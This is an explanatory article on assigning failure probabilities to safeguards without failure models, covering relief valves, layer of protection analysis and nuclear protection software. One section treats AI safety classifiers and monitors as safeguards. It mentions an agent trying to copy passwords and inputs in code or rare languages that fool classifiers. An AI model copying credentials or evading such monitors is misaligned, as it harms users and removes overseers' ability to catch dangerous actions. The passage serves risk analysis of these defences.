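# Generic failure estimates for safeguards without a failure model, in engineering and in AI risk analysis

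## Safeguards, failure probabilities and failure models

A safeguard, also called a barrier or protection layer, is anything meant to stop a dangerous sequence of events. Risk analysts give each safeguard a probability of failing and use these probabilities to estimate how often accidents will happen. They can calculate some of the probabilities from records and from knowledge of how the device breaks. When nobody has worked out how a safeguard fails, they use a standard or summary figure instead. Chemical, nuclear and space engineers have long done this, and AI risk analysts now do something similar for the software that guards AI systems.

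The basic calculation is short. Suppose that the pressure in a chemical reactor runs away once every ten years, that an automatic shutdown fails to stop it one time in ten, and that a relief valve, which ought then to open and let the gas out, fails one time in a hundred. With these illustrative figures the reactor bursts at a rate of

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in ten thousand years. The runaway is the initiating event. A demand is an occasion that calls for a safeguard to act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard fails when a demand arises. The relief valve here faces a demand only about once a century, because the shutdown deals with nine runaways out of ten. Its PFD therefore has to be the chance of failure given that the shutdown has already failed, a condition that NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*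 (2002) attaches to every probability in such a sequence. If one cause can disable both safeguards (a common-cause failure), multiplying their separate PFDs gives too low a figure. Errors also pass straight through the multiplication. If the valve's real PFD is 0.1, the reactor bursts once in a thousand years, and nothing else in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

### Event trees and fault trees

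An event tree lays out the sequences that can follow one initiating event. *Event tree*, a short explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a tree that branches at each plant system according to whether the system succeeds or fails. Every path ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The NRC's glossary illustrates this with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event. The main chute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve chute opens or fails. Only the path where both chutes fail ends in a casualty.

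Analysts draw a fault tree to find out how one of those systems can fail. They put the failure, called the top event, at the top and work backwards from each event to its immediate causes. An OR gate joins causes if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate joins them if all are needed. NASA's example of an AND gate is a power supply that fails only when two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. The probability of the event above an OR gate is roughly the sum of its causes' probabilities, as long as these are small. For an AND gate, it is their product, if the causes are independent.

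A basic event in a fault tree is one that the analyst does not break down any further, and the NRC sets that limit at the most detailed level for which failure data exist. In NASA's notation, a circle marks a basic event that needs no more analysis, and a diamond marks an undeveloped event, which the analyst has not broken down because it matters too little or because the information does not exist. An undeveloped event still needs a probability so that the analyst can calculate one for the top event. Much of the argument over generic figures is about what probability an analyst may assign to an undeveloped event.

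### A failure model for a relief valve

A failure model is an explicit account of the ways a safeguard can fail, from which the analyst calculates its PFD. A relief valve makes a good example because it is so simple: a spring presses a disc onto the mouth of a nozzle, and gas at too high a pressure lifts the disc and escapes. The top event might read "no relief when the pressure is too high", with an OR gate beneath it:

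PFD ≈ P(valve stuck) + P(line blocked) + P(valve isolated by mistake) + P(valve too small)

The sum includes the blocked line because a relief valve rarely sits directly on the vessel. *The Use of Pressure Relief Systems as Single-Channel, Highly Reliable Safety Devices* (Dünger, Molter and colleagues, 2016) treats the inlet pipe, the valve, the discharge pipe and the place where the gas ends up as one chain. Some products freeze solid in the pipes, so plants heat the pipes, and the model should then include the heating. A valve may be too small because its designers picked the wrong worst case or overlooked that liquid would come out with the gas. Isolation by mistake means that a valve somewhere in the line is closed. NASA divides that kind of human error into two basic events, failing to reopen the valve after the last test and inadvertently closing it during maintenance.

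The best data are on stuck valves. In *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*, Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 195 tests of used relief valves, done between 2003 and 2012 at Savannah River, a US Department of Energy site. Mechanics raised the pressure on a test stand until the valve popped open. A valve that needed at least 1.5 times its set pressure counted as having failed to open. Thirteen failed, and the site traced each failure to a cause.

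| Cause | Failures | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Stainless-steel parts stuck together | 2 | Random |
| Manufacturer fitted the wrong spring (one valve, two tests) | 2 | Random |
| Corrosion between two metals in contact | 2 | Random |
| Carbon-steel part unsuited to the job | 2 | User's responsibility |
| No protection from the weather | 1 | User's responsibility |
| Valve left in service 11 to 15 months too long | 4 | User's responsibility |

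Getting from this table to a PFD takes one more step. A relief valve stays shut in normal running, so nobody notices that it has stuck until a test or a demand. If valves stick at a constant rate λ per year and a test every T years finds the stuck ones, the chance that a given valve is stuck climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. On average it is

PFD ≈ ½ × λ × T.

Thirteen failures in 737.7 years of service give a λ of about 0.018 per year. The average interval between tests was 3.8 years, so the PFD is about 0.033, or one in thirty. If only the six random failures are counted, which is all the international standards require, the PFD drops to about 0.015. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that relying on idealised failure rates of this sort gives a false sense of a plant's safety. Thirteen failures is a small number, though, and they came from a group of valves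 that stick more often than others on the same site.

The PFD also depends on what counts as a failure. Dünger and colleagues, who worked for the plant operators Covestro and Bayer, report on 1,000 valves tested straight from service. One opened at 20% above its set pressure, which is a failure under the 10% tolerance they start with. They finally count only valves that do not open at all, which gives zero failures. Savannah River's criterion would also have given zero. The choice of valves probably explains part of the gap between the two sites, since the German tests left out any contaminated with toxic or corrosive substances, and corrosion contributed to eight of the thirteen American failures.

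Despite these uncertainties, the failure model shows what would change the PFD. Savannah River withdrew one valve design and shortened the test interval for two valves. Bukowski and colleagues assume that better maintenance will prevent five of the seven failures for which the user was responsible, which would reduce the PFD to about 0.021. The site will need years of further tests to check this projection, which could not have been made from the figure of 0.033 alone.

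### Why a model may be missing

Sometimes there are too few failures to support an estimate. Dünger and colleagues say that nobody can reliably determine a relief valve's PFD from real failures on demand. Other controls usually act first, so real demands are extremely rare, and after a failure investigators may be unable to tell whether a faulty part or dirt caused it. Estimates therefore have to rely on test-stand results. A new technology lacks even test data, and for a system still in design NASA allows "generic or heritage data" (records from similar or earlier equipment) to bracket the likely performance.

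A more ordinary reason to leave a branch undeveloped is the work involved. A risk assessment of a system like the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees, and people have to build and check every branch. According to NASA, often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event, so leaving a minor branch undeveloped can be sensible. But it is hard to know beforehand which branches are minor.

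Some failure mechanisms are not understood. Stainless-steel parts in relief valves sometimes stick together with no sign of corrosion, and Bukowski and colleagues call the timing of this a complete unknown. They ran their calculation twice, once assuming that two such failures develop gradually in service and once assuming that both appear soon after installation. With yearly testing, their formulas give a PFD of about 0.009 in the gradual case and 0.018 in the early one. The second figure is higher because a fault that appears almost at once is present for nearly the whole test interval, however short the interval is. Not understanding the physics of one failure mode can therefore double the estimated PFD of a device with five or six main parts.

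### Three shortcuts

An analyst without a failure model can fill the gap with a generic value, a summary parameter or an allowance for unknown causes.

A generic value is a PFD taken from a table or rule for a type of safeguard. In layer of protection analysis, a simplified method common in chemical plants, an engineer typically claims one or two "credits" for a relief valve, according to the consultancy E2G. A credit is conventionally a factor of ten, so the valve gets a PFD of 0.1 or 0.01. The Savannah River valves had a PFD of 0.033, so one credit would have been cautious for them, while two would have understated the risk about threefold.

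A summary parameter is a single number in a detailed model that represents a part whose internal failures the analyst has not modelled. NASA gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In experience, 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier can cover, and 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The remaining 5% are spread across 28 minor failure modes, such as a weak signal. Instead of studying these 28 modes separately, the analysts give them a single share and assume that any of them would bring down the system. This makes the share a bounding value, a number chosen not to overstate the true performance. The system's probability of failing from a single cause is then 0.0002, half of which comes from the 28 minor modes. Because their share is a fraction of a total supported by experience with the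 amplifier, it cannot be far wrong unless the total is.

An allowance for unknown causes has no such basis. It covers failures that no one has listed, unlike the 28 amplifier modes, which were listed but not worth the trouble. The analyst adds a branch called "other" beneath the OR gate and estimates its probability by judgement, or from how often past failures had causes missing from the model. The valve with the wrong spring at Savannah River shows why the allowance is needed. It passed its test when new and failed twice in service, and the mechanics took it apart for inspection only because they were more careful than the rules required.

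Any of these shortcuts could give a figure of 0.01, but they need different evidence. A generic value can be based on records of other relief valves, while a summary parameter needs data on the part in question. Neither kind of evidence helps much in setting the allowance, which depends on how much the model leaves out.

### Classifiers and monitors

Companies that run AI models often guard them with other trained models. A classifier is a trained model that labels an input or output as allowed or not, so that the system can block, for example, a request for help building a weapon. A monitor is a system, often a trained model, that watches another AI system's actions or reasoning and raises alarms. It might read a coding agent's log and flag an attempt to copy passwords. Both fit the definition of a safeguard. The demand is the dangerous request or action, and the safeguard fails on demand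 when it does not flag it.

Testers usually report a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous cases in a test set that a classifier or monitor misses. If a classifier passes 20 dangerous requests out of 1,000, the rate is 2%. Entering 0.02 in the event tree as the PFD could be wrong, because the PFD depends on the demand profile, the mix of easy and hard demands that the safeguard meets in use, which may differ from the test set. Valve testers also have to trust that a test stand behaves like the plant, but their problem is milder because they don't face an adversary trying to make the safeguard fail, as testers of classifiers and monitors may.

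A failure model would help here, but a trained neural network doesn't have one like that of a relief valve. Dünger and colleagues can go through the valve part by part because an engineer gave each part a function. The housing may crack, or the stem or spring may break from fatigue, and they argue that in each case the valve opens too early and so fails safely. A neural network consists of numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts together until the outputs fit the examples. No designer gave any single weight a function, so nobody can go through the weights one by one and say what happens when each fails.

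A classifier can also fail without anything breaking. When it misses a dangerous request, the network has usually computed its output correctly from its weights, but the label is wrong. Engineers would call this a systematic error, meaning one built into the design, like a valve that was too small from the start. The formula with λ and T does not apply, because weights do not degrade between tests. Any randomness comes mostly from which requests arrive.

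Analysts can still draw part of the fault tree. The classifier's server may crash, an engineer may switch the classifier off, traffic may bypass it and reach the main model, or a monitor's alarm may go unread. Operators can collect data on these familiar kinds of failure. The branch where the classifier is running but gives the wrong label ends in a diamond, the symbol for an event that is not broken down further. Testers can list inputs that have fooled the classifier, such as requests in code or in a rare language, but nobody knows what share of future misses the list covers.

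There are three main positions on what to write beside a diamond like this. One is to use a standard value for the type of safeguard, under strict rules about when an analyst may claim it. Another is to put a single summary number into a model that is detailed everywhere else. The most demanding is to require evidence from the particular system and give no number without it.

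## The case for standard values used under strict rules

Chemical engineers have built a method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), around standard values. Several companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, and in 2001 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the textbook on it. William Bridges and Art Dowell, the textbook's principal authors, are now among the critics of how engineers use LOPA. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that engineers have probably carried out several million LOPAs, and that many broke the rules.

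LOPA fills a gap between two older methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant section by section, asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much pressure and so on, and judges how likely and how severe each accident would be. *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (Kazarians and Busby, 2018) explains that these judgements differ between teams and even within one study, so one plant may get an extra safeguard while a similar plant does not. A quantitative risk analysis (QRA), which uses fault trees and event trees, is more rigorous but takes so much time that process companies keep it for special cases. LOPA uses the same multiplication as QRA but takes most of the numbers from a list.

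### An overfilled vessel

A LOPA deals with one scenario at a time, usually one that a HAZOP team has found. The analyst

1. looks up the highest frequency that the company will tolerate for an accident of that severity;
2. estimates how often the initiating event happens;
3. multiplies by the probability of any circumstances that the accident needs, such as a flame or a person nearby (these factors are called conditional modifiers);
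4. decides which safeguards qualify for credit, and multiplies by the PFD of each;
5. compares the result with the tolerable frequency.

If the result is too high, dividing the tolerable frequency by it gives the PFD that one more safeguard must achieve.

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a case in which a vessel fills completely with liquid hydrocarbon and the pressure rises until it bursts. The vapour catches fire and someone dies. The company will tolerate this once in a million years. Two initiating events can lead to it. The liquid level control loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. An operator also fills the vessel under manual control at start-up, twice a year, and makes an error one time in ten, or 0.2 times a year.

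| | Level loop fails | Operator error at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High-level alarm fails | 1 (no credit) | 0.1 |
| Pressure control loop fails | 1 (no credit) | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vessel bursts | 1 | 1 |
| Vapour ignites | 1 | 1 |
| Someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The alarm takes its signal from the level loop, so it is no use when that loop has failed. The pressure loop would vent the vessel, but it gets no credit in the first column because it runs on the same control system as the level loop. An operator is always at the vessel during start-up, but at other times operators pass it only on patrol.

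The two columns add up to 0.00012 fatal accidents a year, 120 times the target. The vessel also has an automatic trip that opens a vent at high pressure, and the purpose of the calculation is to find out how reliable that trip must be:

required PFD = 0.000001 ÷ 0.00012 = 0.0083.

IEC 61511, the international standard for such trips, sorts them into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 means a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 between 0.01 and 0.001, and SIL 3 between 0.001 and 0.0001. This company needs a SIL 2 trip, although SIL 1 would almost be enough.

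Both columns use a PFD of 0.01 for the relief valve. If it were 0.033, the figure from the valve tests at Savannah River, the total would be about 0.0004 accidents a year and the trip would need a PFD of 0.0025. That is still SIL 2, but a trip that only just met the original requirement would leave the risk at more than three times the target.

### Which safeguards earn credit

A safeguard gets a value from the list only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. Kazarians and Busby give seven criteria for this, up from three in 2001. The safeguard must work regardless of the initiating event and of every other safeguard that gets credit. It must be able to prevent the accident completely and in time. Its design and upkeep must support the PFD that the analyst claims, and it must be in service when the demand comes, not bypassed or away for repair. Someone must be able to test it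 periodically. The site must prevent unauthorised changes to it, and review and document authorised ones. The defence of standard values depends on these criteria, because 0.01 is meant for a relief valve that meets all seven.

The requirement that safeguards be independent causes the most argument. Bridges and colleagues hold that if they are not, the analyst cannot use LOPA and must draw an event tree or a fault tree instead. They have seen organisations claim a lower PFD by splitting a trip with two sensors and two valves into two trips, although both depended on the same logic unit. The rule also covers people, so an analyst may count a shift of operators only once in a scenario.

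Beedle thinks analysts can take this too far. A fault in the shared control system would probably shut down most of the plant, which would also stop the flow into the vessel. If the level and pressure loops use separate input and output cards, he considers it extremely unlikely that a fault would disable only those two loops. Giving the pressure loop its usual 0.1 in the first column would cut the total to 0.00003 accidents a year. A SIL 1 trip would then be enough, so how strictly the analyst reads one rule can change what the company has to buy.

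### Where the values come from

A table in *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the 2001 textbook, lists the PFDs found in literature and industry beside the one the book uses "for screening".

| Safeguard | PFD in literature and industry | PFD used in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | 0.1 to 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Rupture disc (a plate that bursts at a set pressure) | 0.1 to 0.00001 | 0.01 |
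| Basic process control system | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.1 |

The range for relief valves spans a factor of 10,000. The value of 0.01 is ten times better than the worst figure in that range, so it is not a bounding value, and some real valves will do worse. By contrast, the 0.1 for control systems is at the bad end of its range. According to the table, the relief valve value applies only with adequate design, inspection and maintenance, and a valve's effectiveness is sensitive to the service it is in.

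The control-system value also differs in origin, because it began as a limit on optimistic claims. IEC 61511 does not let anyone claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.1 a year, for control equipment that does not meet the standard. LOPA analysts now routinely enter this limit as if it were an estimate.

CCPS published a fuller list in 2015. Kazarians and Busby cite its PFDs of 0.01 for one relief valve and 0.001 for a pair. If the two valves failed independently, the pair's PFD would be 0.0001, so the higher listed value allows for common-cause failures. A safety interlock, a check valve and a person responding to an abnormal condition each have a PFD of 0.1. Large companies often issue their own lists, and analysts have to justify any departure from them.

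Some companies have simplified further. *Application of LOPA and SIL Assessment to a New COMAH Plant* (Mullins, 2009) describes a procedure for a British plant that was to recover and store flammable gas. A safeguard of any type counted as one layer, worth two orders of magnitude of risk reduction, if it was independent, effective and auditable. A human action counted as half a layer, with a PFD of 0.1.

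The worksheet lists three layers against overfilling the gas holder: level monitors with an alarm, a second alarm with a switch that stops the inflow, and gas detectors on the roof with another alarm. Together they would make the accident a million times rarer at the flat rate, and a thousand times rarer at the 2015 values, which allow a failure probability of 0.1 for an interlock or for a person answering an alarm. For a more dangerous scenario, an explosion inside the plant, Mullins judged the scoring method inappropriate and used separate figures. One of these, 0.01 for the explosion relief panels, was still an assumption.

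### Consistency, cost and rounding

Kazarians and Busby value LOPA mainly for its consistency. Two sites with the same kind of relief valve both use a failure probability of 0.01, and anyone who wants to use a better figure has to justify it. A company comparing its plants should therefore see differences in their safeguards rather than in their analysts' optimism. Bridges and Dowell trust an experienced HAZOP team to judge most scenarios without numbers, but one of them has found LOPA more consistent than the judgement of an inexperienced team.

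LOPA is also quick. Bridges and colleagues estimate that it handles 99% of the scenarios that need numbers, in a tenth of the time of a QRA. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, assess about five safety functions a day with it. They give typical results for an offshore gas platform with 300 such functions: 281 needed no SIL rating, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. These figures imply that assessing all 300 would take about 60 days with LOPA and 600 with QRA, mostly on functions that need no rating. On a new plant, Foord and colleagues would save more time by first sorting all the functions with a cruder chart, at 25 a day, and then using LOPA only for those that come out at SIL 2 or higher.

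Nobody claims the standard values are precise. According to Bridges and colleagues, each is accurate to within about a factor of ten in either direction. Kazarians and Busby say, however, that analysts round towards the worse figure, so that a PFD of 0.07 becomes 0.1, and that finer estimates would seldom change the decision. A full QRA may not be much more accurate. Foord and colleagues point out that many industries have let their reliability databases lapse, and warn that a QRA can look more precise than it is. If the failure rates are out of date, a careful fault tree improves the structure of the estimate but not its inputs.

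Beedle goes further and argues that the strict rules often build in a large safety margin. He recalculates the accident frequency for the vessel, this time with a SIL 2 trip in place, under a series of looser assumptions. When he requires complete independence between safeguards and uses no conditional modifiers, he gets one fatal accident in 100,000 years. He then allows some credit for partly independent safeguards, restores the modifiers, lowers the rates of control failure and human error, and counts failures that routine use would reveal. The result is one accident in 400 million years, which is 4,000 times less frequent. He would keep the rules but wants engineers to look for this margin before they spend money on a better trip.

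His calculation shows how far the answer moves when the assumptions change, but it doesn't establish that the margin is real, because only records from the plant could show which assumptions are right. Rounding towards the worse figure has the same limitation, since it protects the plant only if the analyst's unrounded figure is roughly correct for that plant.

### Relief valves behind closed isolation valves

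The standard value for relief valves has already failed one such test. Plants often fit isolation valves on either side of a relief valve so that mechanics can remove it for testing, and mark them as open with a seal or tag. LOPA's rules require the PFD to cover everything that could stop the safeguard from working, including a closed isolation valve.

While CCPS was preparing the 2015 list, several companies shared their data with the committee. Bridges and colleagues report that the relief valves themselves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02. The chance of finding an isolation valve closed while its tag still showed it open was between 0.01 and 0.04. Adding the two ranges, as for causes under an OR gate, gives a PFD between 0.011 and 0.06 for the whole system. The closed isolation valve accounts for two thirds of the higher figure and nearly all of the lower one.

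The committee therefore cut the credit to 0.1 for any relief valve whose isolation valves are kept open only by seals and tags. A site can claim a better value if an independent audit proves that it leaves these valves closed less than 0.5% of the time. It can also fit hardware that makes them harder to leave closed: a pair of relief valves with a three-way valve that always keeps one path open, a key system that forces operators to open the path before start-up, or position switches that block start-up until the path is open. The audit would need about 600 independent checks to give 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.5%, even if inspectors never found a closed valve.

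The cut could matter a great deal for Beedle's vessel. He justifies the 0.01 by noting that the relief valve is in clean service and large enough for the flow. That covers a stuck or undersized valve, but not one that somebody has isolated by mistake. If this valve has ordinary isolation valves, its PFD becomes 0.1 and the total rises to 0.0012 accidents a year. The trip then needs a PFD of 0.00083, which is SIL 3.

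Bridges and colleagues also state that the first LOPA book gave relief valves a failure probability of 0.001, and that the later committee changed it to 0.01 after being persuaded by industry data. However, the corrected version of the 2001 table already has 0.01. The correction is marked only "Corrected Signs", so an earlier printing may have had a different exponent. Foord and colleagues credited relief valves with a risk reduction of 100 in 2004, so 0.01 was in use long before the 2015 list. Two of the book's principal authors therefore differ from its corrected table by a factor of ten on one of the best-known values in the method.

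The isolation-valve episode gives some support to standard values. The pooled data exposed a problem that no single site had enough data to find, and everyone who uses the list benefits from the correction. But the correction came 14 years after the first book, and an engineer drawing a fault tree for a relief valve would probably write down the missing cause in the first hour.

Bridges and colleagues believe a similar gap remains for automatic trips. The standards base a trip's PFD on its instruments and leave out the chance that someone has bypassed it or has miscalibrated several sensors in the same way. They argue that, with these errors included, a trip rated SIL 3 can turn out to perform only at SIL 1.

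### Values picked from a list

Bridges and colleagues mainly complain that analysts pick a value from a list without validating that their own safeguard achieves it, and that sites don't maintain the safeguard well enough for it to keep achieving that value. A relief valve in clean gas is much more reliable than one in acid, yet both can appear in a LOPA with a failure probability of 0.01. Bridges and colleagues draw on long experience as consultants and do not count cases. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, has published some counts.

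In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Afterwards, companies with similar depots sent HSE their LOPAs for tank overfill, and HSE passed 15 of them to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven in detail and tabulates the numbers from all 15.

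The most common fault in the 15 studies was using values from the tables in IEC 61511 without enough justification. Analysts usually assigned a failure probability of 0.1 to both the tank gauge and the operator who responds to its alarm, with no evidence for either. Two studies took failure rates from general databases and did not adjust them to the site. Many studies did not show that their safeguards were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller was part of more than one safeguard. Only one study checked how its conclusion would change with different inputs, and it varied a single input.

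Two of the sites show how widely the results could differ. Company A received 14 shipments of ethanol a year. To estimate how often excess fuel on a ship would lead to an overfill, its analyst multiplied 14 by three probabilities: 0.001 that a ship carried more than its papers showed, 0.001 that an outside inspector missed the excess, and 0.1 that an operator missed it too. The result was one overfill in about 700,000 years. Chambers and colleagues doubted that the events were independent and thought the frequency too low.

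Company B used the conditions of the job to estimate human error, and calculated that an operator would get the free space in a tank wrong in 4.8% of fills, or about nine of the 192 fills a year. Company A took an error probability of 0.001 from the standard's table for an operator who had to read the gauge, check the free space and calculate how much to pump. The sites and tasks differ, but it is hard to see how that could explain a 48-fold difference.

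Company A estimated a total of 0.000235 initiating events a year and Company B estimated 11.8, about 50,000 times as many. These were the lowest and highest totals among the 15 studies. Part of the gap is real, because Company B filled its tank far more often, and part arose because Company A counted certain operator checks as part of the initiating event. Even so, a manager could not have used these studies to compare the two depots. For LOPA to provide the consistency its defenders claim, analysts have to agree on what each value covers as well as share a table of values.

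The sample is limited to one type of accident in one country, where the method was still fairly new, and the reviewers took each study at face value without other knowledge of the site. The faults also did not always lead to bad decisions. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended replacing an alarm with a SIL-rated system or adding a new one, which Chambers and colleagues thought was a good position to take given the problems. But Company A's study concluded that its existing safeguards were sufficient, based on frequencies that the reviewers did not believe.

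Specialists disagree even about the most familiar value, 0.1. Beedle calculates that if control loops failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, a complex with 200 of them would have a failure every couple of weeks, which seems to him far too many. He has asked LOPA teams about their experience and puts 0.1 at the high end of what they see. Chambers and colleagues warn against assuming that every tank gauge is as good as 0.1. Both could be right about different equipment. Neither can settle whether the standard value is cautious at a particular site, because Beedle describes his inquiries as informal and Chambers and colleagues had no failure records from the depots.

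### Adjusted inputs and overuse

Some analysts add modifiers to a calculated frequency until it meets the target. Bridges and colleagues call this "cooking" the numbers. One of their examples is an eight-hour batch reaction that runs away if cooling fails during a critical two hours. The analyst multiplies the frequency of cooling failures by the fraction of the year the plant spends in that phase. This would be right if the failure had to begin within those two hours. But if a pump trips earlier and nobody notices, the batch enters the critical phase without cooling. The fraction is valid only if the crew confirms that the cooling works before the phase begins.

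Chambers and colleagues found similar problems with modifiers in the British studies. The probabilities lacked justification and tended to be lower than the reviewers expected. Several analysts used low staffing twice, once to argue that nobody would be near the fire and again to argue that nobody would die in it.

Bridges and colleagues now advise leaving such modifiers out of LOPA. Beedle shows the drawback with a vessel whose surroundings are empty 90% of the time. If the analysis assumes that someone is always nearby, the vessel's trip has to be SIL 3. He compares the vessel with a fired heater, where an operator always stands beside the burner and introduces a flame at start-up. Without modifiers, the vessel's risk looks 10 to 100 times worse than it should relative to the heater's, and the company may spend its money on the wrong one. Banning modifiers removes an easy way to manipulate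 the result, but it also discards accurate information about where people are.

The originators also think companies use LOPA too often. They expected analysts to apply it to 1% to 5% of a HAZOP team's scenarios, mainly the ones that confused the team, but some of their clients insist on 100%. Bridges and colleagues think the effort is wasted on about 95% of scenarios, and that it tires the team and takes time away from finding new hazards, which LOPA cannot do. The Buncefield explosion shows why finding new hazards matters. They write that few analysts would have foreseen such an explosion, because the prevailing view was that petrol does not easily explode. Better PFDs would not have corrected a LOPA that assumed a pool fire.

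Lastly, they warn that any calculated frequency below one in 10,000 years is meaningless, because mistakes by the operators and maintenance staff whom all the safeguards share will outweigh all other causes of failure. They cite nuclear power as evidence. By their account, calculations for US licences put the frequency of a core meltdown at one in a million years per reactor, but the world's reactors have had eight meltdowns in about 9,000 combined years of operation, or roughly one per thousand years.

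That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because three of the eight meltdowns are reportedly unpublished and the worldwide total includes reactors, such as Chernobyl, that never went through US licensing. Still, the five published meltdowns alone would make the real rate several hundred times the prediction. If the warning is roughly right, it applies to much of what LOPA is used for, because Beedle's target was once in a million years, as were 13 of the 15 targets in the British studies.

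### Validation, maintenance, records and audit

Bridges and colleagues still support standard values, but they want a site to keep showing that its safeguards meet them. The site should maintain each safeguard well enough to achieve the PFD used in the LOPA, test it, record the results and have someone audit the records. If the site's own tests give a worse result than the standard value, the standard value no longer applies. To claim a better value, the site must defend it statistically and in writing.

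The originators note that some plants base such claims on 20 years of operating history. For a single valve tested once a year, that is too little evidence, because 20 tests without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a valve that fails about one test in seven.

Bridges and colleagues would also have sites report a near miss whenever someone finds a safeguard in a failed state, or whenever a demand reaches the last one or two safeguards. They think there should be 20 to 100 such reports for every loss, and estimate that industry files about two. People are the least tested safeguards. LOPAs everywhere include operator response to alarms with a PFD of 0.1, but most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing it.

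Maintenance is the least settled part of this remedy. Apart from the standards for automatic trips, the industry's codes were not written to achieve a particular PFD, so an engineer can follow them fully and still not know whether the safeguard's PFD is 0.01. Bridges and colleagues suggest relying on experienced operators and mechanics until the codes improve, and checking plant data for anything outside the expected range. But a plant with 30 similar relief valves, each tested once a year, would need ten years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred fail their tests.

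## The case for one summary number inside a detailed model

A nuclear plant's risk model may contain thousands of basic events, but analysts often represent the software in the plant's protection system by a single event with a single probability. The protection system compares temperatures, pressures and water levels with set limits, and if they cross those limits it shuts the reactor down and starts the emergency cooling. Plants are gradually replacing the analogue electronics in older protection systems with computers. Engineers have to estimate how often the software will fail, whereas mechanics can put a relief valve on a test stand and see whether it sticks.

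### Faults that designers build in

*Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2012), guidance from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains why the usual methods are hard to apply to software. Hardware ages, so its operating record yields a failure rate. Software faults come from mistakes in the specification or the programming, not from wear, and have no effect until the plant produces the inputs that trigger them. A PFD for software therefore has to cover both the chance that such a fault exists and the chance that a demand will trigger it.

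Spare channels give little protection against these faults. Suppose that a protection system has four identical channels and acts when any two of them call for a shutdown, so that it fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel failed independently one time in a thousand, the probability of losing three would be about

4 × 0.001³ = 0.000000004.

But all four channels run the same program on nearly the same readings, so a fault that defeats one will probably defeat the others. The beta factor is the share of a channel's failures that also hit the other channels. According to EPRI, analysts often set beta to 1 within a system, even for channels with different equipment, because most digital failures come from errors in the specification that all the channels follow. If the software has a PFD of 0.0001 and beta is 1, the system's PFD is at least 0.0001. That is 25,000 times the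 figure for independent channels, and adding more channels will not improve it.

EPRI recommends starting with one event, a "super-component", for the whole digital system. The analyst gives it a rough probability, raises that by a factor of 10 to 100 and recalculates the plant's risk. If the result hardly changes, the rough number can stay. If it changes a lot, the analyst divides the system into sensors, processors and voting units, and checks what each design does to prevent particular failures. This is a good argument for using a rough summary number, but only where the result depends little on it. The number only has to be accurate enough for its effect on the result, and the analyst can measure that effect with the detailed model around it.

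EPRI's worked examples show how an analyst might choose the number.

| Equipment | What the analyst knows | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| New trip unit for circuit breakers | Rigorous development, but the supplier won't reveal the algorithms or share its operating data | 0.001 |
| Programmable controller | Development followed the nuclear software standard | 0.0001 |
| The same controller | A further review confirmed design features that prevent most unsafe failures | 0.00001 |

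The international standard IEC 61226 suggests 0.0001 as the lowest PFD anyone may claim for a system built to the highest quality criteria. EPRI's example uses this limit as its estimate, as LOPA analysts do with the limit for control loops, and then divides the PFD by ten to account for the further review. The review is a good reason to trust the controller more, but the factor of ten is engineering judgement.

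### Complexity and verification

A Nordic research project tried to make that judgement more systematic. In *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014) derive the PFD of an application program, the part of the software that decides whether to act, from how thoroughly the developers verified it and how complex it is. They use the program's safety integrity level (SIL) as a measure of verification, with 0 for software that meets none of the levels. Complexity depends on factors such as the program's size, number of inputs and any built-in delays, and the analyst rates it high, medium or low. In *SICA*, Tyrväinen, Bäckström and colleagues (2016) later published a method for measuring complexity.

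| Verification level | High complexity | Medium complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

The table reduces to a formula. If V is the verification level and C is 1, 2 or 3 for high, medium or low complexity, then

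PFD = 10^−(V + C).

Nobody measured these 15 values separately. Bäckström and colleagues say they assumed the hundredfold difference between high and low complexity. They justify the table partly with operating data and partly with the values analysts already use, so the table's agreement with current practice is not independent evidence for it.

The values are also optimistic compared with the standard that defines the levels. The table assigns 0.001, the lowest value in the SIL 2 range, to highly complex SIL 2 software, and a value 100 times lower to simple SIL 2 software.

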